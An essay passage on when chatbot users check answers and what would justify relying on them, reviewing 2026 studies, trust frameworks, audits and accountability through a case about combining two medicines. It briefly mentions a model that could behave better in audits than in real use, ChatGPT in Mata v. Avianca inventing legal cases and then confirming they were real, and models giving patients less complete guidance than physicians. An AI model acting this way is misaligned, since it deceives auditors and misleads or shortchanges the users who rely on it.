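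With an AI that is right 90% of the time, someone who copied every answer without thinking would score 90%, well above the 67% in the table. If the system is good enough, people lose more accuracy by ignoring it than by surrendering to it. This is a problem for anyone who objects to surrender because it makes people less accurate, but not for Quattrociocchi and colleagues, whose objection doesn't depend on accuracy.

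Average accuracy on puzzles is an imperfect guide to the woman's case, though, because her alternative to the chatbot's answer is to admit that she doesn't know and ask the pharmacist. For the puzzles, the alternative was the participant's own attempt. In the film experiments, it was usually an attempt too, and otherwise a blank space.

Suppose the chatbot is right about such medicines 95% of the time and the pharmacist 99%. If the woman would otherwise have guessed, with an even chance of being right, believing the chatbot cuts her risk of a false belief from 50% to 5%. If she would otherwise have asked the pharmacist, it raises the risk from 1% to 5%. People often consult a better source because they don't know the answer, so it can be a serious loss when a chatbot's reply makes them think they do, even if the chatbot is quite accurate.

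## When users check, and whether checking helps

After reading the chatbot's reply, the woman with the two medicines could still have phoned the pharmacist or read a leaflet. Nobody can check every answer, and checking many of them would waste time. A simple rule gives a rough guide to when a check is worth the trouble, and several studies from 2026 record how often users check and what they gain from it.

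### What a check is worth

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *q* the probability that a check would catch the error, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. A check pays if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, a check catches 60% of errors, and acting on a wrong answer costs $100. A check is then worth up to $3, or nine minutes to someone who values their time at $20 an hour. If only 0.5% of answers are wrong, the same check is worth up to 30 cents, or just under a minute.

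High stakes can make an answer worth checking even when errors are rare. If a wrong answer about her medicines could cost the woman $20,000 in hospital bills, it is worth spending $60 on a check even when only 0.5% of answers are wrong. She should phone the pharmacist even if she thinks highly of the chatbot.

The rule ignores checks that make people reject true answers. If a check does this to a share *f* of true answers, and each rejection costs *G*, it pays only if

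*pqL* − (1 − *p*)*fG* > *c*.

With *f* at 1% and *G* at $20, mistaken rejections cost about 20 cents per check. That hardly matters when a check is worth $3, but it removes two thirds of the value of a 30-cent check. As the chatbot gets better, mistaken rejections cancel out a larger share of a check's value.

In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) derives a similar rule for readers of research papers, who can also ignore a paper. A reader gains *V* by using a correct result, loses *D* by using an incorrect one, and assigns probability *ρ* to the paper being correct. If checks catch every error, checking is better than ignoring the paper when *ρV* > *c*, and better than trusting it when (1 − *ρ*)*D* > *c*. If checks catch only some errors, the second comparison becomes the rule above.

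Suppose *V* is $20 and *D* is $100. If a perfect check costs $3, the reader should ignore sources that are right less than 15% of the time, trust those that are right at least 97% of the time, and check the rest. If it costs $10, she should trust any source that is right at least 90% of the time. Once it costs $16.67 or more, she should never check, and should trust any source that is right at least 83% of the time. So people can have good reason to stop checking a source when checking becomes more expensive, even if they have learned nothing new about it.

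In Kuhle's model, the share of papers that readers check shrinks towards zero as papers become easier to write. Readers have no more time than before, so they give up more when they check one paper instead of reading others. Chatbot users are in a similar position if they ask 30 questions a day where they once looked up two.

### How fewer errors can leave users less informed

By this rule, users can reasonably check less as chatbots improve. But the rule assumes that users know the error rate, and checking is one of the main ways they learn it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) makes this point about AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. As these agents make fewer errors, checking becomes less useful for catching errors and more useful for keeping users' trust in line with the agents' accuracy.

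Suppose a company's update raises a chatbot's error rate from 0.5% to 5%. A user who checks every answer and catches 60% of errors will need about 33 answers, on average, to catch one. A user who checks one answer in 20 will need about 670. At three questions a day, the first user gets a warning after about 11 days and the second after more than seven months. The second user may have been right to skip each of those checks given what they believed about the chatbot, but that belief was out of date.

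Checks can also benefit people who didn't make them, because developers have more reason to be careful if somebody is likely to notice their mistakes. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeated game. Developers offer either safe systems, which cost more to build, or unsafe ones, for which they may be penalised. Some users adopt a system without ever checking it, some never adopt it, and some check every time. Others check until they have seen several safe results in a row and then check only occasionally, which is how the model represents trust.

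In one set of simulations, using a safe system gave the user a payoff of 4 units. Making a system safe reduced the developer's payoff by an extra 0.5, while the penalty for an unsafe system was only 0.1. When checking reduced the user's payoff only slightly, all developers soon offered safe systems. When each check took away 0.5, users stopped checking once systems were safe, developers then switched to unsafe systems, and users started checking again, in repeated cycles. When each check took away 1, most users stopped checking early on, developers switched to unsafe systems, and users eventually abandoned the technology.

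The units are arbitrary, so we can't tell from these simulations how easy checking has to be in practice. Developers in the model choose to be unsafe, whereas a chatbot can get worse at a subject without anyone intending it. Users in the model who check can see whether a system is safe, which is much easier than finding out whether two medicines interact. These differences would probably make a decline harder to notice than it is in the model.

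*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) describes a related problem in the supply of knowledge. Later models learn partly from new text by people who have found something out, but people who can ask a model have less reason to find things out. Le applies Rogers' paradox, a result from research on cultural evolution. Copying takes less effort than learning, so it spreads until copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves. If the effort of finding something out equals a tenth of the value of a right answer, and asking the model takes no effort, people will keep switching to the model until it is wrong a tenth of the time.

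Le shows that checking can be a stable way to avoid this outcome under some conditions. A person who checks a copied answer, and investigates when it fails the check, adds information that the model didn't have. Companies can also help avoid the outcome by paying experts to supply new knowledge.

### What conversation records show

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for signs of checking in 489,283 exchanges, each made up of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Some came from conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had shared publicly. The rest came from ChatGPT users who had agreed to have their conversations collected. The most recent were from October 2025.

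A language model sorted the users' messages. In 368,644 exchanges, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that somebody could check. Biswas and Lin counted a message as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation, such as "What is your source?", as challenging if it disputed the answer, and as accepting if the user simply carried on. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers.

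The answers gave users little to inspect. In 31.9% of them, the chatbot appealed to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The true share with appeals to authority is probably closer to 21%, because a manual review of a small sample found that only 67% of the detected appeals were genuine. The figure for web addresses may be too low, because the records don't preserve everything users saw. For example, only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, a search service that normally shows its sources, contained a written address.

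The wording of an answer was only weakly related to whether users questioned it. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were 10% more likely to check it rather than accept it, and 4% more likely to challenge it. Biswas and Lin also tried to predict how users would respond. Predictions based on features of the answer scored 0.551, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the topic, the user's purpose and the stage of the conversation scored 0.592.

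In a tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. This group included 14.0% of conversations about technical help and 5.2% of those about writing. The difference may be because faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it, so users discover errors without looking for them.

The records don't include whether users clicked on links or looked things up elsewhere, so someone who confirmed an answer in a textbook and then carried on would count as accepting it without checking. They also don't include what users privately believed, or whether the answers they challenged were wrong. All the recorded checking consists of questions to the chatbot, which count as verification only if they lead to evidence that doesn't depend on the chatbot, such as a real document that the user then reads.

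The 28.7% also leaves out every answer to which the user didn't reply. If the woman reads that her medicines are safe together, closes the app and takes them, her decision isn't counted. People who got what they wanted and left might have accepted answers more often than those who kept talking, or they might have checked elsewhere.

### Checking with a search engine at hand

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what people did outside the chatbot. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension tracked the pages they visited.

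Participants still depended on the chatbot even though they could search the web. After adjustment for other factors, their odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 didn't visit any. Participants were no more likely to visit one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

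Participants tried to judge which answers needed checking. They were more likely to visit ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. But people who thought so also tended to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong, which slightly lowered their accuracy overall. They couldn't estimate the rule's *p* well for a particular answer.

Visiting more ordinary websites didn't predict higher accuracy either. This is less surprising because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, and took the wrong options from misleading search results. For example, they asked which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia list put Venezuela ahead of it. A web search was therefore a poor check on these questions, but would catch more errors where sources agree. The leaflet in the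 woman's box would be a much better check if it named the other medicine.

The chatbot's own links made up only about 1% of the ordinary pages that participants visited. In a smaller study, *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy to the students, who didn't feel they needed to open the cited pages. When students did check, they often went to the same sources as Copilot. This can reveal that Copilot misread a page, but not that the page is wrong.

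In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who consulted more AI sources, such as other chatbots or the AI summaries in search results, were more accurate than those who consulted fewer. But a given participant did no better on the questions for which they consulted more AI sources than usual. So the extra sources may not have caused the higher accuracy. People who use several AI tools may just be better at such questions.

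The benefit was also clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the researchers couldn't distinguish the association from chance. This is unsurprising because AI models share many of their errors. Yazan and colleagues suggest checking one AI tool against others as an alternative to web search, but their results only weakly support this.

Participants who said they were familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check significantly more often. They may have been better at judging what they found when they checked.

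### A friendly manner and a button for checking

Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner. Some participants got a neutral version, and others got a warm one that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high for the warm version. Warmth didn't significantly change how often people checked, and only seven participants mentioned it when explaining how they decided what to trust.

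Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, found a similar effect with false health information. As McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, the researchers told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it a question from a prepared list and got false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that conversation makes people less inclined to think of the assistant as a machine that lacks intuition.

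Participants also saw one of four versions of the page. One had no means of checking the answer, one had a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong, one had an optional verification button, and one had a verification button they had to click before continuing. The warning alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button used it.

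Another experiment suggests that warnings have little effect. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data on 508 people and found no significant effect. A general warning gives readers no new information about the particular answer they are reading, so they may have little reason to treat that answer differently.

The button looks more promising, but the design of Liao and Sundar's experiment favoured it. Every answer was false, so anything that made people more suspicious counted as an improvement. A mixture of true and false answers would have shown whether the button helped people tell them apart or just made them doubt everything. People who chose to click may also have been more sceptical to begin with, though this doesn't apply to those who had to click.

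About half of the participants didn't check a health claim when they could do so with one click. They were testing an assistant for researchers, not deciding how to treat a cancer, so *L* was close to zero for them and even one click might not have seemed worthwhile.

### Trying to catch a chatbot out

A user could also look for a chatbot's faults before relying on it. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to do this. In 551 conversations, the participants tried to get a chatbot to produce problematic, questionable or unfair responses, and flagged any they noticed. They often did not find the problems they had expected. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found anything wrong.

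University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* argues that many participants treated their trick questions as an audit and concluded that the chatbot was reliable if it passed. It says they tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or instructions for something illegal, and were poorly equipped to find subtler ones, such as implicit bias.

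Looking for faults and finding none is some evidence that there are none, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find them. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a chatbot has a serious bias or has none, and that their questions would reveal the bias, if it exists, 20% of the time. If they find nothing, their estimate of the probability of bias should fall only from 50% to 44%. An expert who also finds nothing, but whose questions would reveal the bias 90% of the time, could lower the estimate to 9%. An amateur who feels as reassured as the expert has overestimated how likely their own questions were to reveal the bias.

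Trusting a chatbot more after finding a problem is harder to justify. It could be reasonable if the problem was milder than the person feared, or if the rest of the conversation showed that the chatbot was useful. Tolsdorf and colleagues think participants relied heavily on performance and usefulness, and treated the chatbot's output as deliberate and reasoned. But a helpful, quick chatbot may still be biased, so those impressions were poor evidence on the question participants set out to answer.

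Participants who trusted the chatbot more at the start were also less likely to flag problems. If trust makes people less likely to notice faults, and testing raises trust even when it reveals faults, amateur testing could make misplaced trust worse. The woman's early comparisons with the leaflets were better tests, at least for common medicines, because the leaflets contained the right answers.

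### Checking without distrust

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) proposes that checking is a routine, like proofreading, which people can keep up while trusting the source. Researchers often assume that people check because they don't trust. In the paper's survey of 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily, 36.6% agreed that they generally trusted a chatbot's answers, and 67.3% said they double-checked its information before acting on it. The correlation between the two was 0.01, so people who trusted chatbots more were about as likely as others to say they checked.

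Someone who believes a chatbot is right 99% of the time can still reasonably check a figure if an error could get them fired. Pyae's participants seem to have been selective about what they checked. When asked what they always verified, 68.0% chose factual content, 51.6% numbers, and only 36.6% creative ideas.

Routine checking also helps with the problem that arises as chatbots improve. People who check only answers that look suspicious will miss errors that look right, and they learn little about how often such errors occur. Someone who checks every twentieth answer, however plausible it seems, gets a fair sample of the chatbot's accuracy on the questions they ask. They might take months to notice a decline in accuracy, but someone who checks only suspicious answers might never notice it.

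Pyae's survey is weak evidence that trust and checking are unrelated, though. It measured each with a single question, and most of the participants were students, many of them in computing or engineering. The results are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.15 to 0.17. Five participants gave the same answer to all ten rating questions, which could hide a negative relationship. Without them, the correlation was −0.12, which could still be due to chance.

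Yazan and colleagues tracked people's behaviour and found that those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources, especially ordinary websites, and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. But the researchers measured trust after the task, so some participants may have reported less trust because their checks had just exposed mistakes.

The two studies' findings may also differ because of the stakes. Pyae asked about information that people meant to act on, while Yazan and colleagues used trivia. Doubt about the source is one of the few reasons to check an answer that doesn't matter much, but even people who trust the source have reason to check when a lot depends on the answer.

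Part of the disagreement is about the word "trust". *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) defines trusting someone as monitoring them less, as Bashir and colleagues do. On that definition, someone who checks everything doesn't trust the source, even if they say in a survey that they do. Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude has the same implication. Pyae means something closer to predictive trust, which a person can have while checking. Researchers don't yet know how much believing that a chatbot is reliable makes people check it less. Experiments that change people's beliefs about a chatbot's accuracy could help answer this.

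### What people say and what they do

F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports an April survey of 1,500 users in the United States and Britain. F-Secure sells security products, so it has an interest in finding that people are worried. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 83.9% had two or more concerns about them. And 35.5% of users said they rarely or never checked responses that sounded confident. As in the earlier Pew survey, people evidently use chatbots despite their doubts.

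People's reports of their own checking can be compared only roughly with records of what they do:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Pyae | People who say they double-check before acting | 67.3% |
| F-Secure | Users who say they rarely or never check confident answers | 35.5% |
| Liao and Sundar | Participants who used an optional check | Nearly half |
| Yazan and colleagues | Participants who visited ordinary websites for all six questions | 41% |
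| Yazan and colleagues | Participants who visited none | 32% |
| Biswas and Lin | Answers that users questioned in their next message | 28.7% |

The 28.7% is a share of answers and the 67.3% is a share of people, so the gap between them doesn't show that people exaggerate how much they check. Someone who double-checks information before acting on it may seldom act on what a chatbot tells them. The experiments also encouraged checking by putting a button on the page or asking people to install software that tracked their browsing.

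Yazan and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tracked people's browsing and then asked the same people how they had decided whether to trust an answer. Of the 199 participants, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Yet only 54 visited ordinary websites for some questions and not for others. Some of the rest may have varied their checking in other ways, such as asking another chatbot. But many people who described deciding whether to check each answer seem to have been following a habit.

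In F-Secure's survey, 89.5% of respondents felt that they were responsible for checking a chatbot, and 42.4% said they sometimes felt uncertain because they couldn't tell whether a response was accurate. Telling such people to check more often would help little unless they also had a way to check that worked. The woman could spend an hour reading about her two medicines online and still not know which pages to believe, while a pharmacist could answer her question in a minute.

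## What would make reliance on AI answers justified

A chatbot would be of little use to the woman with the two medicines if she had to phone a pharmacist after every reply. To be justified in believing its replies without calling, she would need someone else to provide good reasons to trust them. Under recent proposals, this responsibility would fall to the companies that build the systems, the institutions that test them or offer them to the public, and users and their employers.

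### What the system could supply

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, name three properties that would make an AI system a trustworthy source: competence, falsifiability and virtuous behaviour. The researchers, who all work at Google, write mainly about agents, systems that look for information and act on it with little supervision, but the properties also apply to a chatbot that answers a single question.

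Competence means reaching an agreed level of accuracy in a subject before people widely use the system for it. Experts would supervise the tests and have to repeat them, because facts change and one change affects others. A system that learns there is a new pope, for instance, should also revise its answers about the Catholic Church's views. For medicines, a tester could wait until a regulator adds a warning to one drug, then see how soon the chatbot changes its answers about combining that drug with others. Good results would replace the evidence of reliability that the woman lost when she stopped comparing replies with leaflets.

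A falsifiable answer is one that other people can test and possibly prove wrong. The system should list its evidence, explain how it weighed conflicting sources, and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. A reply about the two medicines might include the assumption that the user's kidneys are healthy. A tester could then add that the user's kidneys are failing and see whether the reply changes. If it doesn't, the stated condition probably played no part in the answer. A falsifiable answer would at least give the woman or her pharmacist reasons to examine.

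The virtues Marchal and colleagues mean include truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge and willingness to revise a belief. They require only that the system behave as a person with these virtues would, regardless of its internal workings. A tester could dispute a mix of true and false answers, sometimes with sound evidence and sometimes by mere insistence, and check whether the system changes its answers only in response to the evidence. If it did, users would have some of the grounds for trust that a pharmacist's conscientiousness provides.

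Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, define a system as epistemically trustworthy if it gives a particular user adequate grounds to rely on, check, dispute or reject its output. The same chatbot could therefore be trustworthy for a pharmacist but not for her customer, which makes their term closer to what other philosophers call justified trust. Besides accuracy, they require epistemic humility, epistemic access and resistance to epistemic injustice.

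A system has epistemic humility if it tells users when an answer is uncertain or outside its competence, explains what to do about it, and keeps the warning in place when they ask for confirmation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT invented cases without a warning and then confirmed that they were real. A test of first replies alone would miss the false confirmation, so testers should compare the system's confidence with its evidence over several turns. Accuracy tests can't replace this comparison. Karnatak and colleagues cite MetaMedQA, a medical test that checks whether models can identify questions where none of the options is correct. High scores on ordinary medical tests didn't guarantee that they could.

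Epistemic access means users can find out which evidence supports a claim and how strongly, see why the system chose those sources, and challenge the answer. Researchers could test it by checking whether people can tell, in a realistic amount of time, if the cited page supports the claim. For a public chatbot, the people tested should be customers like the woman, since a pharmacist might easily judge a page that she can't.

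In one kind of epistemic injustice, a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, people give someone's word less credit because of prejudice about who that person is. Testers can look for something similar in AI models by keeping the facts of a question the same and changing who seems to be asking. The IatroBench benchmark did this with 22 clinical cases and five models, which gave more complete guidance when the question seemed to come from a physician. In one case, a psychiatrist got detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got a general referral. An AI judge would have been unreliable for grading these replies, since it found no harm in 73% of those that a physician had rated harmful because of what they left out.

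Karnatak and colleagues hold that a system must meet all three conditions, and that an average score would hide a failure on one. This is convincing for humility and access, because a user who sees no warning has little reason to check, and a warning is of little use to someone who can't check. But a belief may still be justified when the third condition fails. If the chatbot gives the woman a full and correct answer and she confirms it in a leaflet, her belief seems justified even if the chatbot would have given a doctor more detail. The condition matters for her belief when the chatbot's treatment of her makes the answer worse, for example when it discounts a symptom she reports.

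Declining to answer can also make an assistant seem incapable. AVA, an assistant that answers professionals' questions from a collection of reports, declined 40–70% of questions when it had about 50 reports, and users took the refusals as a sign that it couldn't do much. Once it had more than 4,000 reports and declined fewer than 10% of questions, users saw a refusal as information about the evidence.

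### Signs that a model can imitate

Both frameworks depend on signs the user can see, such as hedges, citations and stated conditions. Karnatak and colleagues draw on Edward Craig's account of the good informant, who is likely to be right and has some detectable feature that indicates this. If companies train models to display that feature because users or regulators reward it, the models may learn to display it on wrong answers too.

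Karnatak and colleagues use the term "misinformed deference" for cases where people attend closely to a sign of reliability that turns out to be uninformative. A careful user can then do worse than a careless one. Telling people to slow down and look again won't help if they look at the same misleading confidence score. Marchal and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the mere presence of an explanation can make people rely on a system too much.

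Karnatak and colleagues recommend basing warnings on things that can be measured, such as whether the retrieved sources agree, instead of on the model's statements about its own confidence. This should make imitation harder, but someone still has to check whether answers with warnings are wrong more often than answers without them. Users can't do that from a handful of conversations, and the company has an interest in the result.

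### Error rates for each kind of question

Britain's Government Digital Service has published accuracy figures for its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, which answers only from official guidance and links to it. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published government content, and many of the inaccurate answers were incomplete, not false. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers were accurate, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions would get an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 none.

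Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) says that where guidance is limited, the team prefers a partial answer or none to a misleading one. The chatbot is therefore designed to have some humility and a good deal of access. But the 90% figure is an average over all topics, and a user with a tax question needs the figure for tax.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body, put common tax questions to the chatbot in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports accuracy below 90%, though from a much smaller sample. When the testers asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot said no capital gains tax would be due. But the tax office generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. When they asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to return a winter heating payment, the reply began with a confident no,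 which was right only if the person's total income stayed below £35,000. The reply then recommended checking this and linked to the correct page, but someone who read only the first line would have missed both.

Researchers have begun to measure the accuracy of chatbot answers about medicines separately. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* compared chatbot replies with fact sheets that experts use, covering four patient questions about each of 20 cancer drugs. Average accuracy was 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini. These scores weigh the true, partly true and false statements in each reply, so a reply could score 95% and still contain a dangerous sentence.

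*Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* sorted questions about medicines into categories. The three chatbots did best on general product information and poorly on medicines for children, supplements and identifying drugs. A parent who moves on from other questions to asking about a child's dose needs this kind of breakdown. But the study had only four questions in each category, and a chatbot that is wrong half the time would still get all four right about once in 16 attempts.

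Convincing figures need far more questions. If a chatbot's error rate is *e*, the chance that it answers *n* questions without a mistake is

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A chatbot that gets 1% of questions wrong has about a 5% chance of answering 300 in a row correctly. So a tester needs roughly 300 correct answers in a row to be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. Testing 50 kinds of question this way would take 15,000 questions, and experts would have to settle the right answer to each one.

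### Audits, and how they age

When a company publishes its chatbot's error rate, it has chosen the questions and graded the answers itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders with secure access to confidential information verify developers' claims. It sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compares the lowest level to the limited outside testing that AI labs already undergo, and raises the problem of finding enough qualified auditors. The proposal covers safety and security, not the accuracy of everyday answers, but auditors could use the same levels for both.

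Outside bodies already test some kinds of answer without special access. The EBU has tested answers to questions about the news, and the British consumer association Which? has tested answers about consumer rights. In the Which? test, ChatGPT wrongly said travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries.

Audits go out of date when the model changes, and GOV.UK Chat's developers built it to make swapping models easy. A tool can also do worse when its cases differ from those it was tested on. Britain's Home Office uses a tool built on GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews, and in a pilot 9% of its summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that spot checks in live use found a higher rate, and that the Home Office planned no independent audit. The group campaigns against such tools, but it drew on ministers'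 answers and official disclosures.

Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. Checking a small percentage can be enough if the summaries are chosen at random. A random sample of 300 would show a 9% error rate to within about 3 percentage points, even if the tool had produced 100,000 summaries. Justified reliance depends on somebody continuing to draw random samples, publish the results and act on them.

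Some auditors plan to repeat their tests. Full Fact intends to publish a series of assessments over a year, scoring chatbots on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The Open Data Institute (ODI) has released the code and data for a test of questions about British public services, and intends to refresh the test regularly. Publishing corrections once is not enough, since Full Fact (2026) found in August that several chatbots gave misinformation about false claims even after it had written about them. Marchal and colleagues also want a public log of important model updates. The woman could then see that an error rate was for a model she no longer used.

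A model might also perform better in an audit than in use. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Auditors could avoid much of this problem by sampling answers that real users have received, as the Home Office's spot checks do. They would need the users' consent or a reliable way to remove personal details, since people who ask about medicines often mention their illnesses.

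### People who answer for errors

A published error rate doesn't make anyone responsible for the errors, so it can't close the testimony gap. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, proposes that companies face consequences when their systems confidently give wrong answers, and that audits report how quickly companies correct those answers. These measures would give companies a reason to avoid false assurances, similar to the one human speakers have.

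The existing examples of accountability for AI answers are weak. GOV.UK Chat's lead product manager, Sam Dub, replies under his own name to readers' questions on the team's blog, including one about why it chose a commercial model. That is a good start, but it doesn't make up for a wrong tax answer. Two ministers answered an MP's letters about the asylum tools, though Open Rights Group found some official replies contradictory and says the Home Office withheld key information. In *Mata v. Avianca*, named people were held responsible for the errors, but they were the lawyers who had used the chatbot.

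### What users and workplaces could do

Hila divides the work among three tiers. In the first, individuals learn what a language model is and what it does badly, and resist taking an instant answer when they need to understand something. In the second, libraries, employers and other institutions set norms for good use. In the third, organisations or lawmakers impose binding rules, which might forbid certain uses or require chatbots to steer people toward better ones.

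The first tier would give users their own reasons for relying on an answer. The other two could help the woman more, because they would protect the chain of experts she depends on. For example, a pharmacy might forbid its staff to pass on a chatbot's answer about a combination without first looking the combination up. Its customers would then benefit without having to learn about language models.

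A duty to check AI answers falls hardest on the people least able to do it. LITRG advises users of GOV.UK Chat to read the whole reply, follow the links and take screenshots, and reminds them that they remain responsible for complying with the tax rules. The advice is sensible as things stand, but many people turn to a chatbot because they find the official guidance hard to follow. An accountant can check the answers more easily and has less need of the chatbot. Professionals also differ in how easily they can check answers. Karnatak and colleagues mention unequal access to databases, and Schwartz's firm had only limited access to federal cases.

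Asking more of chatbot users than of patients isn't a double standard, because examiners and licensing bodies have already done much of the work of judging doctors' reliability. Nobody asks patients for their doctor's error rate, and they seldom judge how reliable their sources are with any care, which is all Hila asks of the woman; she doesn't have to understand pharmacology. If somebody did the same work for chatbots, it would become a double standard to ask more of their users.

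### The two medicines again

In the first version of the case, the woman gets only a fluent reply that she may take both medicines. She doesn't know how often such replies are wrong, and she can't name anyone who vouches for this one.

In the second, the same reply comes through a pharmacy's website. It links to the official leaflet for one of the medicines, which she opens and reads. According to the page, a recent outside audit of the current model found that 2% of the replies that called a combination safe were wrong. A named pharmacist has taken responsibility for the service, reviews samples of its replies and takes calls from customers.

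| Theory | Fluent reply only | Leaflet, error rate and pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Process reliabilism | Satisfied only if the chatbot is in fact reliable on such questions | Probably satisfied |
| Safety | Satisfied only if the reply could not easily have been wrong | Probably satisfied if the leaflet would have shown a danger |
| Internalism | Not satisfied | Satisfied, unless it requires her to know how the model works |
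| Reductionism | Not satisfied | Satisfied if she has grounds of her own for trusting the pharmacy or the auditor |
| Non-reductionism | Satisfied only if the default covers chatbots | Satisfied for what the leaflet and the pharmacist tell her |
| Assurance view | Not satisfied | Satisfied only if the pharmacist's responsibility extends to this reply |

Only the second version gives her reasons she can state. A strict reductionist would point out that the leaflet and the audit are also testimony, so she would need her own grounds for trusting them, such as her experience with leaflets and this pharmacy.

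How much the leaflet adds depends on where the chatbot got its answer. Suppose that leaflets warn of 90% of dangerous combinations and never warn of a safe one. If the chatbot's errors have nothing to do with gaps in the leaflets, finding no warning lowers the risk that the combination is dangerous from 2% to about 0.2%:

(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98) ≈ 0.002.

But if the chatbot took its answer from the same leaflet, the answer may be wrong only when the leaflet leaves out something relevant. Reading the leaflet would then leave the risk at 2%. The pharmacist is more useful in that case, because she may know of a danger the leaflet doesn't mention and can ask about the woman's kidneys.

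The leaflet is the kind of independent support Pritchard asks for. Together with the pharmacist's advice, it could justify the woman's belief even if she gave the chatbot no weight. Of the three additions, only the error rate is mainly a reason to trust the chatbot itself. That rate might be enough for a combination whose worst effect is drowsiness, but a 2% risk of a hospital stay is a good reason to call the pharmacist.

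She also has to use what is on the page. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants rarely opened the chatbot's own links. If the woman doesn't open the leaflet either, it gives her no further reason to believe the answer. If she also skips the line about the audit, an internalist would judge her belief much as in the first version.
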